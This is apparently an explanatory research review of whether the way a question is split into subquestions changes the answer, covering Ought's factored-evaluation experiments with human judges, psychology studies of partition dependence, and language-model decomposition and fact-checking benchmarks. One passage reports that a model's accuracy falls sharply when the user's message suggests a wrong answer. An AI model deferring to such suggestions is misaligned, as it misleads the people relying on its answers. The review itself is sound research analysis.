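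An expert began by reading a film review by the critic Roger Ebert. The expert wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The same expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and quotations. A second expert read the review and added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations. The judges saw neither the review nor the other steps of the argument. What they did see depended on the depth:

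- *Depth 0.* The judge saw only the claim.
- *Depth 1.* The judge saw the claim, quotations that supported it, and rebuttals.
- *Depth 2.* Some judges saw the claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was.

At least four people judged each step on a scale from 0% to 100%. The study reduced each step's judgments to one figure by taking a chosen *percentile*. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A low percentile gives the most doubtful judges the most influence. A step counted as valid if its figure exceeded a chosen *threshold*. The study used the weakest-link rule, so it classified a claim as true only if every step was valid.

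The experts built trees for 51 reviews. The analysis covered the 49 with at least four judgments for every step, and used 2,722 judgments. Depth-2 trees averaged 4.2 steps, compared with one step at the other depths. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so for each depth it searched for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping *precision*, the share of accepted claims that were true, above 80%.

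| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72 | 30 | 1 |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

(The columns for depths 0 and 1 include all 51 trees, and the column for depth 2 includes 49.)

Judges at depth 0 had no evidence, so they could only guess. When they had to choose between "true" and "false", they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. The perfect precision in the table is based on only two accepted claims. Rejecting every claim would have given the right answer 51% of the time. Judges at depth 1 got seven more claims right than that, and judges at depth 2 got nine more.

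The arguments helped the judges somewhat, but it isn't clear that four steps helped more than one. Judges reached the right verdict on 33 of 51 claims at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2. The gap in precision comes almost entirely from one additional false claim at depth 1. Ought wrote that the results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly.

Under the weakest-link rule, we would expect trees with more steps to pass less often. Here, trees of each depth accepted 11 claims, but the researchers chose the settings separately for each depth, which could have cancelled out any effect of the extra steps.

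### Different settings, different verdicts

The settings mattered a great deal. Ought gave three examples for the depth-2 trees:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Share of true claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Accuracy varies by 12 percentage points between these settings, but by only about 5 between depths 1 and 2 in the earlier table.

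These figures imply that the setting with the 1st percentile and a 29% threshold accepted 10 claims (nine true and one false), while the setting with the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold accepted 20 (twelve true and eight false). At least 10 of the 49 claims must therefore have received different verdicts. Both settings used the same subclaims, quotations and judgments, so rerun noise can't be the cause. Since a split includes the rule for combining answers, this is the clearest case in the study of verdicts that changed with the split.

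The settings had so much influence because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average judgment was above 50%, even when the expert thought the claim was false. The lowest judgments were still somewhat informative. When the researchers took the 25th percentile of the judgments for each step, nine trees with false claims contained a step below 25%, but only one tree with a true claim did.

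### A quotation that misleads on its own

Ought examined the errors at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, and counted nine false claims that passed and twelve true claims that failed. (Nine is one more than the figures in the table imply, perhaps because one tree was exactly on the threshold.)

Many of the false claims had supporting quotations that were convincing only out of context. Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review. The pattern was:

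P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

For some claims about films, someone who saw only quotations from a review would think the claim more likely true than not, while someone who had read the whole review would be almost sure it was false. One such claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, and the review mentioned that one of them had finished college, but the evidence of their age was hard to fit into a short quotation. Rebuttals were limited to 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

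This is the loss of context described in the previous section, and a different split might have avoided it. If the argument had needed a separate subclaim about the activists' ages, its author would have had to find a quotation about age, and the second expert could have replied with the quotation about college.

In another tree, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but none established what the excitement was about. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap. The second expert could not point it out either, because no quotation from the review states that the argument is missing evidence.

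True claims often failed because the evidence for them was indirect. One review conveyed its approval of a film through a paragraph describing the small humiliations its heroine suffers before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality. Six of the twelve rejected claims had ambiguous or indirect evidence. The experts' mistakes, such as choosing bad or ambiguous claims, contributed to eight of the twelve rejections.

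Some of the remedies Ought proposed would change the split, such as using simpler steps for the false claims and deeper trees for the true ones. Ought evidently expected a different split to change some verdicts. But it had not tried these remedies when it published the study, and said it could not be confident they would work.

### How often did depths 1 and 2 disagree?

Ought's report gives only totals, and the accuracy at each depth isn't enough to work out how often the two depths gave different verdicts on the same claim. Ought called comparing these verdicts "among the most interesting pieces of follow-up work" and published the full dataset, including the judges' explanations.

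The totals limit how many claims the two depths could have disagreed on. Depth 2 accepted 10 of the 24 true claims that both analyses share. Depth 1 accepted eight or nine of them, depending on whether it accepted the true claim missing from the depth-2 analysis. If the depths accepted as many of the same claims as possible, both true and false, they disagreed on one claim out of 49. If they accepted none of the same claims, they disagreed on 22, or 45%. The results in the table are equally compatible with almost no dependence on the split and with a great deal of it.

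If the two sets of verdicts were related only through whether each claim was true, the depths would disagree on about 14 claims. Even that number would be hard to interpret without an estimate of how often verdicts change on a rerun, which could be large given how much the judges disagreed. The published judgments cover about seven judges per step, so one could estimate this by drawing two small groups of judges for each step, applying a fixed percentile and threshold, and counting how often the verdicts differ within a depth. Any additional disagreement between depths would be the effect of the split.

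The study has other problems as a test of the split:

- The researchers chose the settings after seeing the data, and chose them separately for each depth.
- Judges at depth 1 saw up to 400 characters. At depth 2, those who judged the main claim saw up to 600, although some of the extra characters carried no information.
- The person who wrote a claim also built the argument for it, and had instructions to write claims that depth-2 trees would support best.
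- These authors worked for Ought and knew the purpose of the experiment.

Even a careful reanalysis would only compare a short and a long version of one person's argument. Two people arguing independently for the same claim might have chosen different subclaims and quotations, but none of Ought's reports on these experiments compares independent splits of one question.

Evans (2020) briefly summarized the study in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, posted on the forum LessWrong. A commenter, Wei Dai, later wrote that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had planned. Ought went on to work with language models instead of human participants.

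### Changing only the list of branches

Psychologists have tested a simpler kind of split. They divide the possible causes or outcomes of an event into a list and ask people to estimate the probability of each item. They change only the list and assign people to lists at random, so they can check whether the groups' estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

The classic experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts a system's possible failures into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted in 2012) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had seven branches: a weak battery, faults in the starting, ignition and fuel systems, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch.

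Other participants saw the same tree without three of its branches. They should have put the failures from the missing branches under "all other problems". In one comparison, that branch should have grown from 8% of failures to 47%, but it grew only to 14%. Participants instead assigned most of those failures to the other branches still on the list, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Experienced mechanics did better, but "all other problems" still grew only about half as much as it should have. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested several explanations for this finding, including that people fail to think of causes that aren't on the list.

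A decomposer who overlooks a possibility can't rely on a final subquestion like "Is there any other cause?" to make up for it. People also attributed more failures to a branch when Fischhoff and colleagues presented it as two branches, but adding detail within the branches had only small effects.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, which would explain many such results. "Unpacking" a description into specific cases brings more possibilities to mind or makes them more vivid, so the event usually seems more likely. Unpacking the alternatives to the event makes it seem less likely.

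Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford by describing a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Both groups knew that the patient had only one condition and that their probabilities should add up to 100%.

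| Diagnosis | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 19% | 15% |
| Anything else | 50% | 69% |

(The figures for ectopic pregnancy are what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%.)

The longer list halved the probability of gastroenteritis, although it contained no new information about the patient.

### When each person sees only one branch

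The doctors at Stanford got a whole list, whereas a node in factored cognition usually gets only its own subquestion. Another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues was closer to factored cognition. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University, and each physician estimated the probability of just one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%.

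Suppose a tree had to estimate the probability that this man would die within ten years. One decomposer might ask for the probability of each of the three outcomes in which he does, and add the answers to get 95%. Another might ask only for the probability that he lives longer than ten years, and subtract the answer from 100% to get 31%. Both splits cover every possibility and both rules for combining the answers are valid, but the first result implies that he will almost certainly die within ten years and the second that he will probably live longer.

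Each average comes from only about 13 physicians, so these figures are rough. But the researchers' 95% confidence interval for the total is 134% to 194%, well above 100%.

People don't overestimate the probability of every outcome they are asked about. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and the other half estimated the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%. The overestimates appeared when there were more than two possibilities and the question left the others unspecified. A decomposer who asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each with two exhaustive alternatives, may therefore avoid some of this overestimation.

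A difference between averages can also correspond to a very small split effect. In another experiment, 148 medical students had to decide whether a woman with a fever and a headache needed a brain scan. Half read a description that mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and the rest read one that also mentioned four more serious conditions. Of the students who read only about sinusitis, 20% thought she needed a scan, compared with 32% of those who read about all five conditions.

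Two students with different lists would disagree about the scan 39.2% of the time. Two with the same list would disagree 37.8% of the time on average, so using different lists adds only 1.4 percentage points. A majority vote among many students would decide against the scan with either list.

### A pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, also suggested that people start by giving every item on the list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on the number of items, an effect called *partition dependence*.

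Suppose someone believes a cause has a 10% probability, but gives an answer halfway between that belief and an equal share. With three listed causes, the equal share is 33%, so they will answer about 22%. With six, they will answer about 13%.

The Stanford doctors only partly fit this pattern. An equal split would give each item 33% on the short list and 17% on the long one. The doctors' answers for gastroenteritis were very close to these figures, but their answers for ectopic pregnancy barely changed between the lists, so the number of items isn't enough to predict people's answers.

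In five studies, Fox and Clemen found partition dependence both for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. They concluded that earlier explanations, such as people forgetting what isn't on the list, can't fully account for the fault-tree result. The bias was smaller in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

Combining many people's opinions does not necessarily remove the effect. The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, describes a 2013 study of prediction markets, in which people trade assets that pay out if an event happens. An asset's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. For the temperature in Münster, Germany, the average price was 0.354 for 20 to 23.9 °C and 0.496 for anything higher, a total of 0.85. An asset that covered both ranges cost only 0.707. Such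 gaps averaged 0.149 for weather, 0.229 for sports and 0.267 for finance. If each subquestion in a tree went to a large group and the market price was used as the answer, the tree would have the same problem.

Later attempts to repeat such experiments have had mixed results. According to Peer Community In, a peer-review platform, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several studies of partition dependence with 603 participants and mostly reproduced the findings, though with weaker effects. This is indirect evidence about how splitting a question affects the answer, because those studies suggested different partitions through the question's wording, without changing an explicit list. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2017) ran three experiments in which a total of 300 participants chose sweets from several bowls. They found no clear evidence that the grouping affected the choices, but choosing sweets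 is a different task from estimating probabilities, and they did not dispute that the effect exists elsewhere.

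## Do language models answer differently when the same question is split differently?

Researchers can run two splits of one question many times each with language models, which would take far too long with people. Most have instead compared methods to see which scores highest. In their data, answers do change when the split changes, but they rarely report how much answers change when rerunning the same split.

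### Three sets of subquestions for each problem

The most direct data come from Tarasov and Shridhar (2024), in *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models*. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write three separate sets of subquestions for each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems.

In one problem, Betty has half of the $100 she needs for a wallet, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. One set had four subquestions: how much money Betty has, how much her parents gave her, how much her grandparents gave her, and how much she still needs. The same model then answered the subquestions in each set and gave a final answer.

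| Sets that led to the right answer | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4,052 | 55% |
| Two | 1,139 | 15% |
| One | 866 | 12% |
| None | 1,343 | 18% |

On 2,005 of these 7,400 problems, or 27%, some sets led to the right answer and others didn't. The final answer must have varied on more problems, because two wrong answers can also differ. If you pick a problem at random and then two of its three sets, there is an 18% chance that only one of them leads to the right answer.

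It isn't clear how much of this the split caused. GPT-3.5 answered each set only once, at a *temperature* of 0.7, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. If it had answered the same set three times, some of its answers would probably have changed too. Counting only whether the answer is right, the effect of the split could be anywhere between 0 and 18 percentage points.

More varied splits might have made a larger difference. All three sets came from the same prompt, so some may differ in little more than wording. The answering model also saw the whole problem along with the subquestions, so unlike an isolated node, it could make up for a missing or misleading subquestion.

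GPT-3.5 was also bad at predicting which of its own splits would work. Tarasov and Shridhar had it rate three times whether each subquestion was useful, and it rated about 90% of them useful every time. Sets of subquestions with no negative rating led to the right answer 72% of the time, compared with 62% for sets with at least one.

### How much would have changed on a rerun?

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, measured how much results vary between identical runs. They tested ten reasoning strategies on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and compared 12 models using one simple prompt. They ran everything 30 times on six tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two different Wikipedia paragraphs, the best strategy outscored its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs, so someone who ran each once could easily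 have ranked them wrongly.

The results varied about as much at a temperature of 0 as at 0.7, although many researchers set it to 0 to remove this noise. At 0, a model always picks the most likely next word. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest that the remaining variation may come from how providers process requests, or from randomness in the strategies themselves.

They don't report how often the answer to a single question changes, but it can be roughly estimated. About 27% of the variance in the 12 models' scores remained after accounting for the task, the model, the question, and how well each model did on each question. This should mostly be variation between runs of the same model on the same question.

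If a model gets a question right with probability p, the variance between its runs is p(1 − p). Two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance. The average score was about 0.5, so if every answer were simply right or wrong, the total variance would be about 0.25. Taking 27% of that and doubling it gives about 14%. The same calculation for the ten strategies gives about 11%. (The paper also attributes only about 1% of the variance to repeats, but that seems to count only shifts that affect a whole run.)

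If GPT-3.5's answers to the mathematics problems were equally noisy, the split effect on them would be about 4 to 7 points. This estimate is little more than a guess, since it combines different models and tasks.

### One answering model, several decomposers

Tarasov and Shridhar also ran an experiment that left much less to chance. They trained small language models to write subquestions like GPT-3.5's, then gave both the small models' subquestions and GPT-3.5's to the same answering models. They tested these on 1,319 new problems, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. The table shows the share of problems each answering model got right with the worst of the small models' splits and with GPT-3.5's.

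| Answering model | Worst splits | GPT-3.5's splits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 22% | 45% |
| LLaMA 13B | 18% | 35% |
| LLaMA 7B | 11% | 23% |

With GPT-3.5 answering, the gap is 21 percentage points, so at least 278 problems went from right to wrong. If the fixed settings removed all random variation, the effect of how the question is split is at least 21 points.

The split effect can't be zero, even if a lot of noise remained. Suppose one split of a problem leads to the right answer with probability p, and another with probability r. The split effect on whether the answer is right is then (p − r)². The average of p − r is 0.21, and the average of the squares can't be smaller than the square of the average, so the split effect must be at least 0.21², or about 4.5 points, apart from sampling error.

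But this is mostly a comparison between good splits and bad ones. The small models were versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and their splits probably left out necessary steps or included irrelevant ones.

In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) compared several better ways of splitting HotpotQA questions into subquestions. One fixed system answered the subquestions, and a recomposition model combined the results. They trained the recomposition model five times on the same subquestions to measure how much its score varied by chance between training runs. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The harder version of the test adds misleading paragraphs so that models can't rely on shortcuts.

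| Source of the subquestions | Original test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| No subquestions | 77.0 | 65.2 |
| Picked at random from a large collection | 78.4 | 70.9 |
| Picked for similarity to the question | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Written by a model trained without examples from people | 80.1 | 76.2 |
| Written by an earlier system with hand-made rules and examples | 79.8 | 76.3 |

Retraining the recomposition model gave these scores a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.4 points, so the gap between random and model-written subquestions on the harder test, more than 5 points, is much too large to be training noise.

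The subquestions helped mainly by leading the answering system to relevant text. The system returned the whole sentence that contained each answer. The recomposition model scored 80.2 on the original test when it received these sentences without the subquestions, but 76.9, about the same as with no split, when it received the subquestions without answers. This may also explain why random subquestions helped. Perez and colleagues had replaced the names in them with names from the original question, so even an irrelevant subquestion could lead to a useful sentence.

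The system scored almost the same with the two best sources of subquestions, although those sources produced their splits in very different ways. The scores don't show whether it got the same questions right in both cases.

In *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*, Khan, BG and colleagues (2023) counted the answers that changed. A vision-language model, BLIP-2, answered questions about pictures. Another model then wrote one subquestion, BLIP-2 answered that, and then it tried the original question again. On a set of questions that require outside knowledge, BLIP-2 was right about half the time without any help. The subquestions changed its answers as follows, depending on who wrote them:

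| Model that wrote the subquestion | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Text model, 250 million parameters | 10% | 53% |
| Text model, 11 billion parameters | 10% | 24% |
| BLIP-2 itself, 3 billion parameters | 8% | 11% |

All three decomposers made BLIP-2 less accurate overall. Its accuracy fell to about 29% with the smallest decomposer and was about 48% with BLIP-2's own subquestions. The decomposers corrected errors at similar rates, and differed mainly in how often they turned BLIP-2's correct answers into wrong ones.

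By contrast, subquestions written by people raised BLIP-2's accuracy from 79% to 84% on another set of about 22,000 questions, even though BLIP-2 still had to answer the subquestions itself. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a question only when the model is unsure of its first answer.

In *Iterated Decomposition*, a 2023 study by Ought, a human helps decompose tasks for language models. If this raises accuracy, the split evidently matters. But if someone revises a split until the answers improve, the split is fitted to those questions, and the gain might be smaller on new ones.

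### Answering subquestions together or apart

Even with the same subquestions, the answer can depend on what the model sees when it answers each one. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of answering subquestions, using a model related to Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model either wrote and answered all the subquestions in one continuous text, or answered each one in a separate context and then combined the answers.

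The model was right 85.6% of the time in one context and 81.8% in separate contexts. Some subquestions made no sense on their own, and the model sometimes repeated them without fixing the problem.

The order reversed when the user's message suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 29.1 points to about 57% in one context, and by 9.2 points to about 73% in separate contexts. Nodes with their own contexts don't receive the user's suggestion unless the decomposer copies it into a subquestion.

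The model wrote new subquestions for each method, so this comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* avoids this problem by using one split for each of its 1,433 factual questions, which the researchers checked by hand. The models answered the subquestions either all in one prompt or one at a time in separate calls, with the earlier answers filled in where needed.

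For GPT 5.1, answering the subquestions in one prompt or in separate calls made little difference on the easiest questions. On the MuSiQue question set, however, accuracy was 54% with one prompt and 46% with separate calls. At least 8% of the final answers must have changed, even though the subquestions were the same.

A fair comparison of two splits therefore has to give the nodes the same kind of access to the rest of the problem. Results from models given the whole problem probably underestimate how much the split matters in factored cognition, because those models can use the original question to compensate for a bad split.

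### GPT 5.1 with and without a split

The same paper also compares these answers with the models' answers to the whole question. The comparison is between a split and no split, but it shows how answers can change while accuracy stays the same.

GPT 5.1 gave the same answer with and without subquestions between 60% and 94% of the time, depending on the set of questions and on whether it used one prompt or separate calls. Smaller models were much less consistent. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer between 24% and 66% of the time.

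GPT 5.1 changed about 280 of its 1,433 answers, or one in five, when all the subquestions were in one prompt. The paper's figures imply that 72 of these changes turned a wrong answer into a right one and 83 did the reverse, so accuracy hardly changed. In the remaining 125 or so cases, both answers were wrong.

(The paper reports that both answers were wrong in 67% of disagreements, not 45%. But its percentages fit a total of 471 questions, which is far more than the number of disagreements implied by its agreement rates. The 67% seems to include questions on which GPT 5.1 gave the same wrong answer twice.)

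Splitting a question can correct an answer or introduce an error, as two examples show. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked how many more career home runs one baseball player hit than another. Without a split, it answered 142. With subquestions, it identified the players as Willie Mays and Jackie Robinson, recalled their totals of 660 and 141, and subtracted to get the correct answer, 519. It evidently could recall the totals but hadn't combined them correctly without the split.

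The other question was when the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier* was born. Gemini answered correctly when the question wasn't split. When a subquestion asked who the artist was, Gemini named the wrong person and then gave that person's date of birth. A split that never asked for the artist's name might have avoided the mistake. The correct answer to the whole question may have been luck, or Gemini may have recalled the date but not the name.

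To check whether this was more than rerun noise, the researchers also had some models answer the whole question seven times, and tested whether disagreement between these answers was a sign of error. They scored each method's error detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreement between reruns scored 0.76, and disagreement between the answers to the whole question and its split version scored 0.73. For Llama 3.3, the scores were 0.65 and 0.81. So splitting the question revealed errors in Llama that asking again did not, but for Gemini the two methods worked about equally well.

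For GPT 5.1, the paper reports only whether at least four of the seven answers agreed, which is a cruder test. On MuSiQue, only 5% of the model's wrong answers failed this test, while 59% changed when the question was split. This gap is weaker evidence for an effect of splitting than it looks, because answers pass the test even if four runs give one answer and three give another. In that case, two runs picked at random disagree 57% of the time.

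The researchers also had another model write its own splits, and judged 103 of 120 to be valid. The paper compares the subquestions in these splits with those in the original splits, but not the answers they lead to. Comparing the answers would have directly tested whether the choice of split matters.

### Choosing the number of steps

A decomposer also has to choose how finely to split a question. Qasim, Zhang and Rehman (2026), in *Complexity Agnostic Recursive Decomposition of Thoughts*, built CARD, a system that estimates how hard a problem is and how many steps it needs. It leaves easy problems whole and splits the others into the estimated number of steps. They compared it with a method that splits every problem into three levels.

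On GSM8K, with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, CARD was right 89.2% of the time and the fixed method 87.9%. Without its estimate of the number of steps, CARD tended to use too many steps, and its accuracy fell to 78.4%.

These figures call for some caution. CARD also varies the number of attempts at each step, from one to ten, so the split isn't the only difference between the methods. The paper reports no reruns. Its results for the four quarters of the problems, grouped by difficulty, average 86.7% for CARD and 82.1% for the fixed method, and these averages don't match the overall figures.

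Teng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling*, found a much smaller effect when they changed how their system used subquestions. The system splits a problem, solves the parts that don't depend on the others, and rewrites what remains as a simpler problem. On 1,000 competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini answered 83.6% correctly with the full method, 82.9% without the split, and 82.7% when it received only the first independent subquestion as a guide.

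They also found that accuracy was lower on problems with more subquestions. But a decomposer will naturally use more subquestions for a harder problem, so this doesn't show that a finer split lowers accuracy. To separate the effect of the split from the effect of difficulty, someone would have to split the same problems both coarsely and finely.

### One triangle, two answers

Teng and colleagues give a worked example in which two ways of splitting a question lead to different answers. In triangle ABC, AB is 10, AC is some length b greater than 10, and sin B = 3/5. Two different triangles fit this description, and the question is how much longer BC is in one than in the other.

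The correct answer is 16. Since sin B = 3/5, cos B can be either 4/5 or −4/5, depending on whether the angle at B is acute or obtuse. The law of cosines then gives a length for BC in each case:

- If cos B = 4/5, BC = √(b² − 36) + 8.
- If cos B = −4/5, BC = √(b² − 36) − 8.

The difference is 16 for any b greater than 10.

One split led to the answer 0:

| Subquestion | Answer |
|---|---|
| What are the known values? | AB = 10, AC = b, cos B = ±4/5 |
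| What is sin A in terms of b, by the law of sines? | 3b/50 |
| What is the length of BC, by the law of sines? | 100/b |
| Are there different cases for angle A that affect BC? | No |
| What is the difference between the two lengths? | 0 |

The other led to 16:

| Subquestion | Answer |
|---|---|
| What are the known sides? | AB = 10 |
| What other conditions are there? | AC = b, which is greater than 10 |
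| What is cos B? | ±4/5 |
| If cos B = 4/5, what equation links BC and b? | b² = BC² − 16·BC + 100 |
| If cos B = −4/5, what equation links BC and b? | b² = BC² + 16·BC + 100 |
| What is the difference between the two lengths? | 16 |

Both trees included the crucial fact that cos B has two possible values, but in the tree that gave 0, no later subquestion used it. The subquestions asked about different cases for angle A, although the two triangles come from the two possible angles at B. One also asked for sin A by the law of sines, which led to the formula sin A = 3b/50. This is wrong because it makes the sine greater than 1 whenever b is above about 16.7. The tree that gave 16 had a separate subquestion for each value of cos B, so neither could be overlooked.

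Without any split, the model answered 6. It considered only cos B = 4/5, then made up the rest of the calculation.

This example shows how a split can lead a model away from a fact it has already found, but not how often that happens. Teng and colleagues chose it to illustrate their method and show only one run of each version. The successful version also rewrote the problem halfway through, so the subquestions weren't the only difference.

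They also describe a case where a subquestion left out necessary context. The task was to name the executive producer of a film with music by Jerry Goldsmith. In both versions, the model began by listing four such films. In one version, the next subquestion was about the executive producer of each film, and the answer gave three names, including Ronald Shusett, the expected answer. In the other, the next subquestion was only "Who is the executive producer?", and the answer was Steven Spielberg. The original question was a poor one, because several people fit the description.

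Two splits can also share a mistake. When the question was whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera of plants, two versions of the split asked about each plant separately. In both, the model answered that Cypress is a genus, so both trees gave the wrong final answer. (The genus is called *Cupressus*.)

### What is missing for current models

None of the models in these studies is still among the strongest available, not even GPT 5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3, BLIP-2 and the small GPT-2 models are several generations old, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what a model can do in December 2026.

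Newer models probably depend less on the split when recalling facts or solving school mathematics problems, because they make fewer mistakes. GPT 5.1 is more consistent than smaller models, which fits this. But people would want to use factored cognition for questions that models still get wrong or that have no single correct answer. Better performance on easy questions is little reassurance that the split won't matter for those questions.

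None of the studies described here gave a current frontier model two reasonable splits of each question and ran both splits more than once. An experiment that did this with 1,000 questions, two splits per question and two runs per split would take only 4,000 runs. If the true effect of the split were about 5 percentage points, the experiment would normally measure it to within about two points.

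## Does the verdict on a factual claim change with how the claim is split?

Many automated fact-checkers split a text into small claims, check each one against a source, and combine the results. Ought's judges did something similar with claims about film reviews, but in these fact-checkers language models do both the splitting and the checking. Fact-checking is convenient for studying the effect of the split because a researcher can change only how the text is divided, while keeping the text, the source and the checking model the same.

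Two rules for combining subclaim results are common. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the percentage of a text's subclaims that a source such as Wikipedia supports. Other systems use the weakest-link rule, under which a claim passes only if all its subclaims pass.

### Four splits of one sentence

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, use a made-up sentence to show how splits can differ: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." They judge a split by its coverage and two other properties:

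- *Coherence.* The subclaims contain nothing the sentence doesn't say.
- *Atomicity.* Each subclaim is as small as possible.

The real Babbage was an English mathematician, philosopher and engineer who designed early computing machines. The table shows their four splits and the result each would get from a checker that never makes a mistake.

| Split | Subclaims about Babbage | FActScore | Weakest-link verdict |
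|---|---|---|---|
| Low coverage | mathematician | 100% | true |
| Low coherence | mathematician; philosopher; engineer; dancer; food critic; French | 50% | false |
| Low atomicity | French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0% | false |
| High on all three | mathematician; philosopher; food critic; French | 50% | false |

The low-coherence split matches the best split's score only by chance, because it adds one true claim (engineer) and one false one (dancer). An incoherent split can also hide an error. In an example from *DecMetrics* (2025), the decomposer turns a false statement about the actor Lanny Flaherty's birth into a true one, so the text gets credit for a claim it doesn't contain.

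The split with low atomicity is harder to fault because its two subclaims contain everything in the sentence and nothing else, yet the score is 0% instead of 50%. The percentage of the sentence that is true is undefined until someone decides what counts as one claim, so better checkers wouldn't make the two scores agree.

The weakest-link rule tests whether everything in the sentence is true, which is a more definite question. If the checker makes no mistakes, any two splits with full coverage and coherence must give the same verdict. With a fallible checker, the finer split tends to reject more true claims, as explained earlier.

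### The same biographies, seven methods

Wanner and colleagues had 12 language models' biographies of 500 people to score, and they calculated FActScores using different methods to split the biographies into claims. They always checked the claims with the same version of LLaMA, an older model from Meta, which had access to Wikipedia.

GPT-3.5 produced most of the splits, using prompts that included worked examples. One method instead used PredPatt, a program that extracts phrases from a sentence's grammatical structure, and used GPT-3.5 only to turn those phrases into sentences. The table shows averages across the 12 models.

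| Method | Subclaims per biography | Subclaims that the original sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt by Wanner and colleagues, with very small pieces | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0 |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3 |
| The same prompt with two examples instead of eight | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.3 |
| FActScore's examples with a different instruction | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 |
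| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier project | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 |

The scores range from 24.1 to 35.3, but without PredPatt they range only from 33.0 to 35.3. PredPatt produced subclaims such as "Rights are civil" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and 14% of its subclaims did not follow from the original sentences.

That 14% doesn't explain most of the gap. When the researchers removed every subclaim that the original sentence didn't support, PredPatt's score rose to 27.6, but the score with FActScore's own prompt rose to 38.0. The remaining subclaims may have been too odd for the checker. For example, a sentence that mentions civil rights arguably implies that some rights are civil, but a Wikipedia article is unlikely to say so.

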